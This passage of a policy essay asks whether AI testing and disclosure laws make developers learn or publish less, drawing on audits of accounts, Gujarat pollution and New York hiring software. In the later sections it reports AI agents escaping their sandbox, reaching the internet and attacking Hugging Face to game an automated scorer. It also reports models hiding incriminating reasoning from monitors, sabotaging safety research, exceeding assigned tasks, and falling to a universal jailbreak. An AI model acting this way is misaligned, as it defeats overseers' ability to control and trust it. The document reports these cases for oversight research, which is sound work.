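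### How far the comparison with AI goes

The state AI laws resemble the 1976 Act in leaving companies largely free to decide what to test, but they attach fewer consequences to what companies find. Section 8(e) of the Act required companies to report worrying test results promptly, whereas California's list of reportable incidents leaves out the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. An AI developer in California therefore has less to fear from the regulator after a bad result than a chemical company did. The EU's AI Act is closer to REACH because it requires developers to evaluate their models. The chemical files suggest that many developers will do this badly if nobody checks.

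Chemical tests follow standard methods, so an official can compare a company's file with a list of required studies and see what is missing. AI evaluations have no equivalent list, which makes gaps in a developer's file harder to spot. Their results also depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the methods testers use to draw out a model's capabilities. And the tests become less useful as models improve, whereas a rat study from 1990 may still be useful.

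On the other hand, a regulator can test an AI model for itself more easily than a chemical. A government study of whether a chemical caused cancer in animals took six to eight years, and by 1987 the US government had completed such studies on only 308 substances. Outside testers with proper access can learn a good deal about a model in weeks, and there are far fewer frontier models than chemicals. A government that could afford to test each model wouldn't have to rely on what the developer submits.

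EPA also partly got around its need for evidence by identifying 45 families of chemicals whose structure suggested they might be dangerous, and often requiring tests on new members. AI laws use the amount of computing in training in a similar way. Neither measure reveals much about how dangerous a particular product is, but a company can't avoid either by declining to test.

The biggest difference between chemicals and AI may be how quickly harm appears. Wagner limits the argument about lawsuits to slow, hidden harms and accepts that it may not apply when an injury is immediate or a disease is rare enough for doctors to trace it to one substance. Many AI incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are easier to trace than cancer. But misuse of a downloaded model can be hard to trace, and a chatbot's effects on its users' mental health could take years to appear, and the same problems could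 have many other causes.

Chemical companies also had less use for the missing toxicity data than AI developers have for knowledge about their models, because a company can sell a solvent for decades without knowing whether it causes cancer. The comparison with AI is therefore closest for dangers that developers have little reason of their own to test for, such as biological weapons.

Some AI safety frameworks already allow a form of read-across, letting a developer skip tests on a model much like one it has already assessed. As with chemicals, the developer makes the comparison itself, and the new model may have a dangerous ability that the old one lacked. A regulator could test a sample of the models that developers had exempted from testing this way.

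## Evidence from audits of accounts, factories and hiring software

Missing data on a chemical could mean that a company had never tested it, or that it had tested it and not disclosed the results. Researchers have come closer to telling these two explanations apart in three other areas where the law requires companies to examine themselves or pay an auditor to do it: US financial accounts, factory pollution in India and hiring software in New York City.

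A company that fears a bad result can avoid the audit, influence the auditor or withhold the result. Any of these can mislead a regulator. Critics of AI testing mandates make the narrower prediction that the company itself will end up knowing less about its models.

### Weaknesses in financial controls

Companies use internal controls to keep their accounts accurate, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also record it. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX). Section 404 requires companies and their auditors to check whether the controls over financial reporting work, state the result in the annual report, and disclose any "material weakness", the most serious kind of flaw.

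Outsiders can't normally see a weakness that a company hasn't reported, so Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Every company in the sample had a weakness when it published the wrong figures. Only 32.4% had reported one at the time, and the others had told investors that their controls were effective. The share that reported a weakness fell over the years.

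Rice and Weber found signs that some companies failed to report a weakness because they hadn't noticed it, and that others noticed it but said nothing. Companies were more likely to report a weakness when their auditors put in more effort, which suggests that some weaknesses went unreported because nobody looked hard enough. Companies that needed to raise outside money were less likely to report one, which looks more like reluctance. Companies that paid their auditors large fees for other services were also less likely to report one, perhaps because those auditors didn't want to upset a good client.

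The sample leaves out any company that reported a weakness and fixed it before it caused an error, so the 32.4% figure may understate how candid companies are in general.

### The price of having known

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, examined whether companies benefited from disclosing weaknesses in their financial controls. They followed 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, of which 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand and 525 had not. If regulators and investors had been enforcing the law, the companies that had not reported a weakness should have fared worse.

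They didn't. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, a press release about the study, gives these figures for the companies that had reported a weakness:

| What happened around the correction | How much likelier it was if the company had reported a weakness |
|---|---|
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, took action | About 6% |
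| Investors brought a class action | 5–10% |
| The company replaced its chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15–26% |
| The company changed its auditor | 6–9% |

The evidence on SEC action was weaker than the rest. The researchers adjusted for the size of the error, how long it had lasted and how the stock market reacted to the correction. The pattern remained when they looked only at companies that showed signs of deliberately misstating their accounts. Their explanation is that managers who have reported a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it.

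This comes close to measuring what it costs a company to admit what it knows. A cost of this size could stop a test, depending on how the 10% in the press release is read. The earlier AI developer, which expected to pay a fifth of any harm and could buy a partial safeguard, expected testing to cost $9 million and not testing to cost $10 million. If a finding made a successful lawsuit 10% more likely, the developer's share of the harm would rise from 20% to 22% and the cost of testing to $9.5 million, so it would still test. But the figure may be in percentage points. If three in ten silent companies faced a lawsuit, ten more points would be an increase of a third. Testing would then cost the developer about $10.7 million, so it would not test.

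The largest effect was on executives' jobs, so a chief executive who signs a report admitting a weakness seems to run a personal risk. That risk could matter more than the company's legal bill, since executives help decide how hard the company looks for weaknesses.

There are two reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Rice and Weber's earlier paper found that companies in poor financial health were more likely to report a weakness, and such companies may be sued and replace their executives more often whether or not they report one. The adjustments may not have fully removed that difference. The study also covers only companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. Reporting a weakness may have pushed other companies to fix it before their accounts went wrong, and a company deciding whether to look for weaknesses would count that benefit too.

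The study offers less evidence on whether companies chose to stay ignorant. Of the 525 silent companies, 314 acknowledged a weakness when they corrected their accounts. They may have already known about it or found it while making the correction. Some may have been hiding something worse than an error. In a release from the American Accounting Association (2017), a researcher on a later study of control weaknesses and fraud thought its results might explain some companies' reluctance to report.

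Requiring companies to look for weaknesses did not remove the incentive to stay silent about them, because Rice and colleagues found no evidence that companies faced worse consequences for failing to find and report a weakness.

### Made-up pollution readings in Gujarat

The companies in the financial studies chose whether to report, so those that did may have differed from those that didn't in ways nobody measured. Researchers were able to run an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

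Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, though the other rules look strict. Auditors need recertification every two years and can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that files no report can lose its water and electricity.

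*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The pollution control board thought the reports were unreliable and gave them little attention. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the board didn't follow up on them.

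The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit;
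- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting to be checked. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of these plants, and above the limit at 7%. The engineers found 19% of the plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

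The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the engineers' readings did not. If the plants had been running their filters just enough to comply, both sets of readings would have clustered there. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

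### What the reform changed

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at plants under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come merely from using more honest auditors. But the improvement was incomplete, since auditors under the reform still put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

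The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, although the estimate drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. The cuts came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The board's penalties explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70% of cases. Accurate audits therefore put the worst polluters at much greater risk of these penalties than other plants.

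As a group, the polluting plants kept filing audits after the results became harder to control, though critics of testing mandates might have expected them to stop. In the first year, 70% of plants under the reform filed a report, compared with 74% under the old system. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Both differences could be due to chance. Roughly three in ten plants filed nothing under either system. Some had closed or said the rules didn't cover them, while others risked the penalty.

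Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argue that random assignment wouldn't be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit. Anthropic's idea of randomly assigning AI evaluators in high-stakes cases would probably have the same problem. A tentative estimate puts the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. But the reform ran for only two years, and auditors and engineers might have learned to collude if it had lasted longer.

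Repeating another evaluator's work would be easier with AI in one respect, because a second team can test exactly the same version of a model, whereas pollution changes from day to day. But the engineers in Gujarat had a standard way of measuring particles. If a second team of AI evaluators used the same weak elicitation as the first, it would get the same misleadingly low score, so the repeat test would have to be more thorough than the original.

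### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by sex and race. They must also post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The main result is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. But an applicant or a federal agency could use that ratio in a discrimination case. Much of the employer's risk from a bad finding therefore comes from other laws, as it does for AI developers.

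Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers them. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two employers buy the same hiring software. One gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and the interview and references 30% each, so that employer needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it doesn't. Nobody outside either company can see those weights, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the employer's decision. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts. Those who knew how the city drafted the law said software vendors and large employers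 had lobbied for a narrow definition.

### What a missing audit means

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The researchers explicitly reject the conclusion that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use hiring software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it chose not to post, or that it posted somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

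A missing notice is even weaker evidence, because employers may send the notice to applicants by email or post, and the students didn't apply for any jobs.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. It avoided the audit by giving up those tools there, which is a bigger sacrifice than rewriting a description of how it makes decisions.

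Some employers had certainly had their tools audited. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. Another employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have had an innocent reason, such as no longer using the tool, but it didn't answer the researchers' questions.

Wright and colleagues think lawyers may advise employers that breaking the city's law is safer than publishing evidence for a discrimination case. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for a full year. That is more than the $365,000 one company paid to settle the federal case they cite, over software that automatically rejected older applicants. But other discrimination cases could cost much more, and few employers had reason to expect a full year of fines.

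The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same set and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the department responsible.

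The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools. These interviews and demonstrations could help the city judge whether an employer was right to say that the law didn't apply. The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their audits under privilege.

### What the published audits measured

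Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios from the first published audits of hiring software, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Employers with bad results may have kept them private.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier reports had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had the same nine-in-386 chance of being low, about half of such reports would include at least one low ratio, which is close to the later result. Employers did publish some unwelcome results, so the shortage of low ratios is only weak evidence that they hid the worst audits.

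Employers often couldn't learn much about their own hiring from the audits. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and sometimes lets them use test data in place of data on real applicants. At least one audit relied on scores from a random-number generator. An employer could comply with the law that way and learn nothing about whether its software discriminates.

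In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, because of these gaps, 70% of the ratios could really have been below 0.8 in the worst case. If the applicants with missing data were spread across the groups in the same way as the others, the figure was 28%.

An auditor told Groves and colleagues about clients that didn't collect data on ethnicity or gender "because it's sensitive", and then claimed their tools couldn't be biased. Another client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. Employers may have sincere privacy reasons for not collecting this data, and they may have had the same policy before the law. But an employer that never records its applicants' race can't find out whether its software treats applicants differently by race.

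Other employers learned more because of the law. One auditor described clients who were sparing with their data at first but gave full access after the early results showed a problem. Critics of mandates would expect a bad early result to make clients share less. Another auditor said the audits gave each client a single document describing its AI system and got staff talking about how the company should use it.

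### Which companies learned less

| What the company does | Evidence | What the company knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoids the audit** | Three in ten Gujarat plants filed none, and 23 of 26 New York employers said the law didn't cover them | Less than an honest audit would have told it, unless it finds out some other way |
| **Influences the auditor** | Gujarat auditors reported false readings for plants that chose and paid them | Less if the auditor didn't measure, but not if the auditor measured and then lied |
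| **Withholds the result** | New York employers paid for audits and didn't post them | As much as the audit found |

Avoiding an audit is the clearest way for a company to learn less, but the studies offer the least direct evidence about it. A New York employer that says the law doesn't apply may be right, and it may also have tested its software privately. The invented readings in Gujarat show more plainly that an audit can produce no knowledge. Even there, a plant manager could have known roughly how much the plant polluted without the auditor's help.

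It is harder for AI developers than for employers using hiring software to claim that a law doesn't cover them, because revenue and computing power are easier to check than the weight an employer gives a software score. But a developer can leave an unwelcome test out of its safety framework, much as an employer can give the score less weight.

These studies also can't show whether an audit law made companies learn less than they would have without one. Both groups of plants in Gujarat had to be audited throughout the experiment, and the companies in the financial studies all had to report on their controls. In New York, researchers would need to know how many employers checked their software for bias before July 2023, and how many of those stopped once they had to publish the results.

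## Whether AI developers have looked or published less

Frontier developers published system cards for years before any law required them, so researchers can compare what they published before and after a law took effect, which wasn't possible for hiring software in New York. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If it had a chilling effect, newer system cards should cover fewer dangers, describe tests more vaguely or come out later. Other signs would be developers sending more findings through their lawyers and staff complaining that managers turned down research projects.

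Only two of these signs, narrower tests and rejected projects, would mean that developers know less, because a vague or late card may leave out what they found.

There may also be little change to detect. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills by the think tank CSIS, the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirror what the industry already did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers whose system cards already contain the required risk information comply with that part of SB 53. Comparing what developers published before and after January 2026 is also unreliable, because Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025, which gave them three months to prepare, and their duties under the EU's AI Act had begun that August. The public never sees some of what developers now report.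 *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services.

### System cards before and after the law

Anthropic's cards covered a lot before the law and still do. In November 2025, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Opus 4.5's safeguards, honesty, capacity for sabotage and ability to recognise a test. In 2026, it reported five hacking tests for Claude Opus 5, two of them new, along with further tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later card, puts that card's length at over 200 pages.

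Anthropic has also kept publishing bad news. In the card for Mythos 5.1, it disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the isolated environment where testers run it) to read files outside the sandbox. It also acknowledged that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

The harshest comparison comes from Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic published all of this, but Simula's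 researchers thought it had given the results little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. They also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because Anthropic had used its own testing tools or more computing power than most people can afford.

Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which happens when test questions leak into a model's training data. A chilling effect would produce this sort of cutback. But contamination mostly affects whether a high score is deserved, and Simula's researchers still thought Anthropic disclosed more about it than OpenAI or Google did.

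OpenAI's record since January is more mixed. On March 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, an online post, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks that matter to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. As far as the post's authors knew, nobody had tested Pro for safety before its release.

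OpenAI was already leaving out these cards before SB 53 and evidently continued afterward, so although the omission looks like a developer avoiding a finding, the law didn't cause it. The post traces the missing cards back to at least o3-pro, which came out in mid-2025. For GPT-5, OpenAI said that the Pro version was the same model with more computing power behind each answer, so results for the ordinary version were a strong proxy. But extra computing power is one way to get more out of a model, so tests of the ordinary version may understate what Pro can do.

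The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert effort, found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of dangerous request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute was unable to verify the final version of the safeguards. The public therefore knows about the jailbreak but has only OpenAI's word that it was fixed.

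By September, OpenAI was giving more prominence to an unwelcome result. OpenAI uses monitors that read a model's written reasoning as one of its main protections against misbehaviour, and it had found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in that reasoning. OpenAI listed this decline among the most important facts about the launch, and its *Safety overview* (2026), a much shorter document for a wider audience, repeats it. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* adds that in tests by the UK institute, the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task even when the testers had spelled out the limits. In a minority of cases, it carried out simulated attacks on software suppliers.

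Anthropic and OpenAI now correct their cards in public. Anthropic (2026) changed its summary of Mythos 5's alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. OpenAI rewrote parts of the Astra card six days after publishing it, adding a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. In the same update, it removed a chart comparing how often its models reason about how they will be graded. OpenAI noted the removal in the change log and said it wanted to reduce confusion.

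Google's worst lapse in publishing came before the law. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that more information was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on April 16 and left dangerous-capability evaluations to later reports.

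The company's reporting had improved by that November. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains more about the model than earlier cards did, and a separate safety report, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, explains how the company identified ways someone might use the model to develop weapons. The company published another card, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the month after SB 53 took effect. The improvement came after the law was signed but before it took effect, so Google may have been preparing to comply or responding to the criticism it received in the spring.

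Other developers also published little in 2025. Fortune reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and that OpenAI declined to write a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on August 20, six weeks after the model. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of companies' claims about their safeguards, xAI said it had deployed filters against biological and chemical weapons but did not say what the filters did or how well they worked. xAI received an F in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), while Anthropic came first with a C+.

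So most of the long delays and missing reports date from 2025, when no American law required a system card. SB 53 doesn't seem to have reduced Google's and Anthropic's published testing much, if at all. OpenAI's missing Pro cards are a reason to doubt how hard it tests its strongest products, but they aren't evidence of what the law did.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's most damaging disclosure of 2026 concerned the July attack on Hugging Face. Its agents were supposed to be working separately and offline on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, give this sequence of events:

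| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
| **July 4–8** | The agents' activity crashes a server. OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the message board, and restarts the tests |
| **July 8–13** | Agents set up a new board, get back onto the internet and break into Hugging Face |
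| **July 16** | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| **July 17** | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are safe |
| **July 19** | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| **July 20** | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack |
| **July 21** | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face went public. By then Hugging Face had its own evidence and was investigating, so keeping quiet would have been risky. The July announcement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI volunteers bad news. In that first account, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on July 19, but the account left out the warning signs in May.

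OpenAI revealed those in August, in a 37-page technical report and a shorter public summary. It conceded that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It also disclosed that it had software for monitoring agents' reasoning but hadn't run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

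This is much better evidence against a chilling effect. Hugging Face couldn't have known about the warning in May or the missing monitors. The written admission that OpenAI had a working precaution and hadn't switched it on could help a plaintiff. OpenAI published it even though several states had already criticised its security in the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). However, Forlini notes that the report omits the instructions researchers gave the agents and contains less technical detail than Hugging Face's own account.

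OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI because the transcripts were long. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It found that the agents had worked out how to generate the test answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first account had been that the agents were after the answers.

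OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, which began on June 26, and excluded its own handling of the incident from the investigation. METR therefore couldn't look into why the warning in May didn't reach the people who dealt with the server crash in July. OpenAI could also remove anything that wasn't already public, although METR said that, apart from what it noted in the text, the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

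METR explains in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but this is a chilling effect on the investigator, and readers can't tell which sentences it changed.

Developers had cooperated with METR before the incident too. Starting in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) documents 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. SB 53 didn't require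 any of this, and companies that were afraid of findings would hardly have volunteered for it a month or two after the law took effect. In October, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had been using to monitor its own agents.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They may have searched their records because of what had happened to OpenAI, or they may already have known and decided it was a good time to disclose. Either way, they came forward after seeing how much trouble OpenAI's admission had caused it.

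The incident does show that OpenAI had been monitoring its models less than it could. Before July, it monitored many of its training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the tests in which its models were trying hardest to break into systems. Nothing in its account suggests that lawyers or regulators had anything to do with this. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training. This will produce more findings, some of which OpenAI may have to report.

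### Why OpenAI and Anthropic keep two frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic have each had a voluntary safety framework since 2023, and each has now written a second one for regulators. California can fine them for breaking the second, so it matters which promises each document contains.

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. It said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary and would describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar arrangement on May 28. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws, while its Preparedness Framework continues to govern how the company manages the most serious risks.

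The companies have a reasonable case for this. California and the EU define the risks differently and cover different models. A company that wants to revise its own definitions as the science changes would find that awkward in a document that also has to satisfy both sets of rules.

But the arrangement also protects them legally. The law firm ZwillGen warns that misleading statements about a developer's framework can now lead to civil liability. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the law required companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice and not violate it or lie about it. OpenAI published its new framework less than four months later. It gave the growing number of legal requirements as its reason and didn't mention the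 complaint, so the timing is only weak evidence that the complaint prompted the new framework.

The wording of OpenAI's legal framework fits the suspicion that lawyers prefer modest promises. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, and its legal department oversees updates. The framework covers four risks, including harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework the year before, so the law seems to have led it to cover this kind of risk again, but not to test for it much. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

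Other parts are more demanding. OpenAI says it treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. A regulator could hold OpenAI to both commitments, though what counts as "unacceptable" is very open to dispute.

Keeping a voluntary framework separate from the compliance framework is the best evidence so far that the law has changed developers' behaviour as critics expected, because it keeps the more ambitious promises out of the enforceable document. Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, but that applies only to commitments in the compliance framework. Still, a company that promises less in law may test just as much in practice. OpenAI, for example, used its voluntary framework to class GPT-6 Astra as Critical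 and restrict its own use of the model.

### Competition, secrecy and security

Developers were disclosing less about their models by the end of 2025, before SB 53 took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 the year before to 40. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

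Part of that fall comes from changes in the researchers' method. They replaced many of the questions and added xAI and two Chinese companies, and xAI scored only 14. In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report about itself, often with new information, but in 2025 the researchers themselves had to gather the facts on six companies, including Anthropic. Even so, some companies did stop disclosing things they used to disclose.

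What companies withheld suggests that fear of testing laws was not the main reason they published less. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training and how people use their models. Most published the results of risk tests, though often with too little about their methods for anyone to repeat them. If fear of testing laws were the main reason, those results should have been among the first things companies stopped publishing. Competitors would most like to know about training data and computing power, and training data can also attract copyright lawsuits. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher on transparency than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if regulation discouraged disclosure. However, more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

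Reports from inside Google DeepMind also point to competition as a reason for publishing less. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the company had made it harder to get approval to publish and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One employee said the company had blocked a paper that made Gemini look less capable or less safe than rival models. Even without a law to worry about, a company can want to keep such a result from customers who read its papers.

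Competition can also reduce testing, as the Raine family alleged about GPT-4o. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes a similar allegation by the state, that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. According to the complaint, the team responsible for catastrophic risks later admitted that the testing had been "squeezed". These are a plaintiff's claims, but they describe a developer that learned less about its model in 2024, when it had no legal duty to test and was rushing to launch.

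Some secrecy protects intellectual property or public safety. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let METR quote only thirty of the more than one hundred extracts of its agents' raw reasoning in METR's private report. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must describe the kind of material removed and keep the original for five years. California could use those originals to check whether a company had used a security exemption to hide embarrassing results.

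A card can also become vaguer because the tests have stopped working. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a review from early 2026, accepts that Anthropic was right to release the model but argues that the company's process for judging catastrophic risk was breaking down. When a model scores too well for any of the tests to rule out a danger, the developer has to rely on judgment, and its conclusions will sound less definite however hard it looked. OpenAI had the same problem with biology tests that it thought might have become too easy for Astra.

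### Research that nobody started

A system card describes the tests that a developer ran. If a test is missing, the card doesn't show whether a manager rejected it, staff didn't propose it because they expected a rejection, or nobody thought of it. Readers of OpenAI's publications in June 2026 could not have known that it wasn't monitoring its hacking evaluations. They found out because the evaluations went badly wrong. No similar accident would reveal that a developer had avoided a biology test, at least until someone misused the model.

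Findings that a company keeps under legal privilege are just as hard to count, because outsiders cannot read them if the claim of privilege succeeds. People who worked on the research are the most likely to know about them, as in the dispute over Meta's studies of young users.

In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist there, had left after telling colleagues that the economic research team was drifting from research towards advocacy. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. If the account is right, commercial and political interests were enough to affect what researchers could publish, and perhaps what they chose to study. But the research concerned economics rather than dangerous capabilities, and WIRED didn't attribute the reluctance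 to a testing law.

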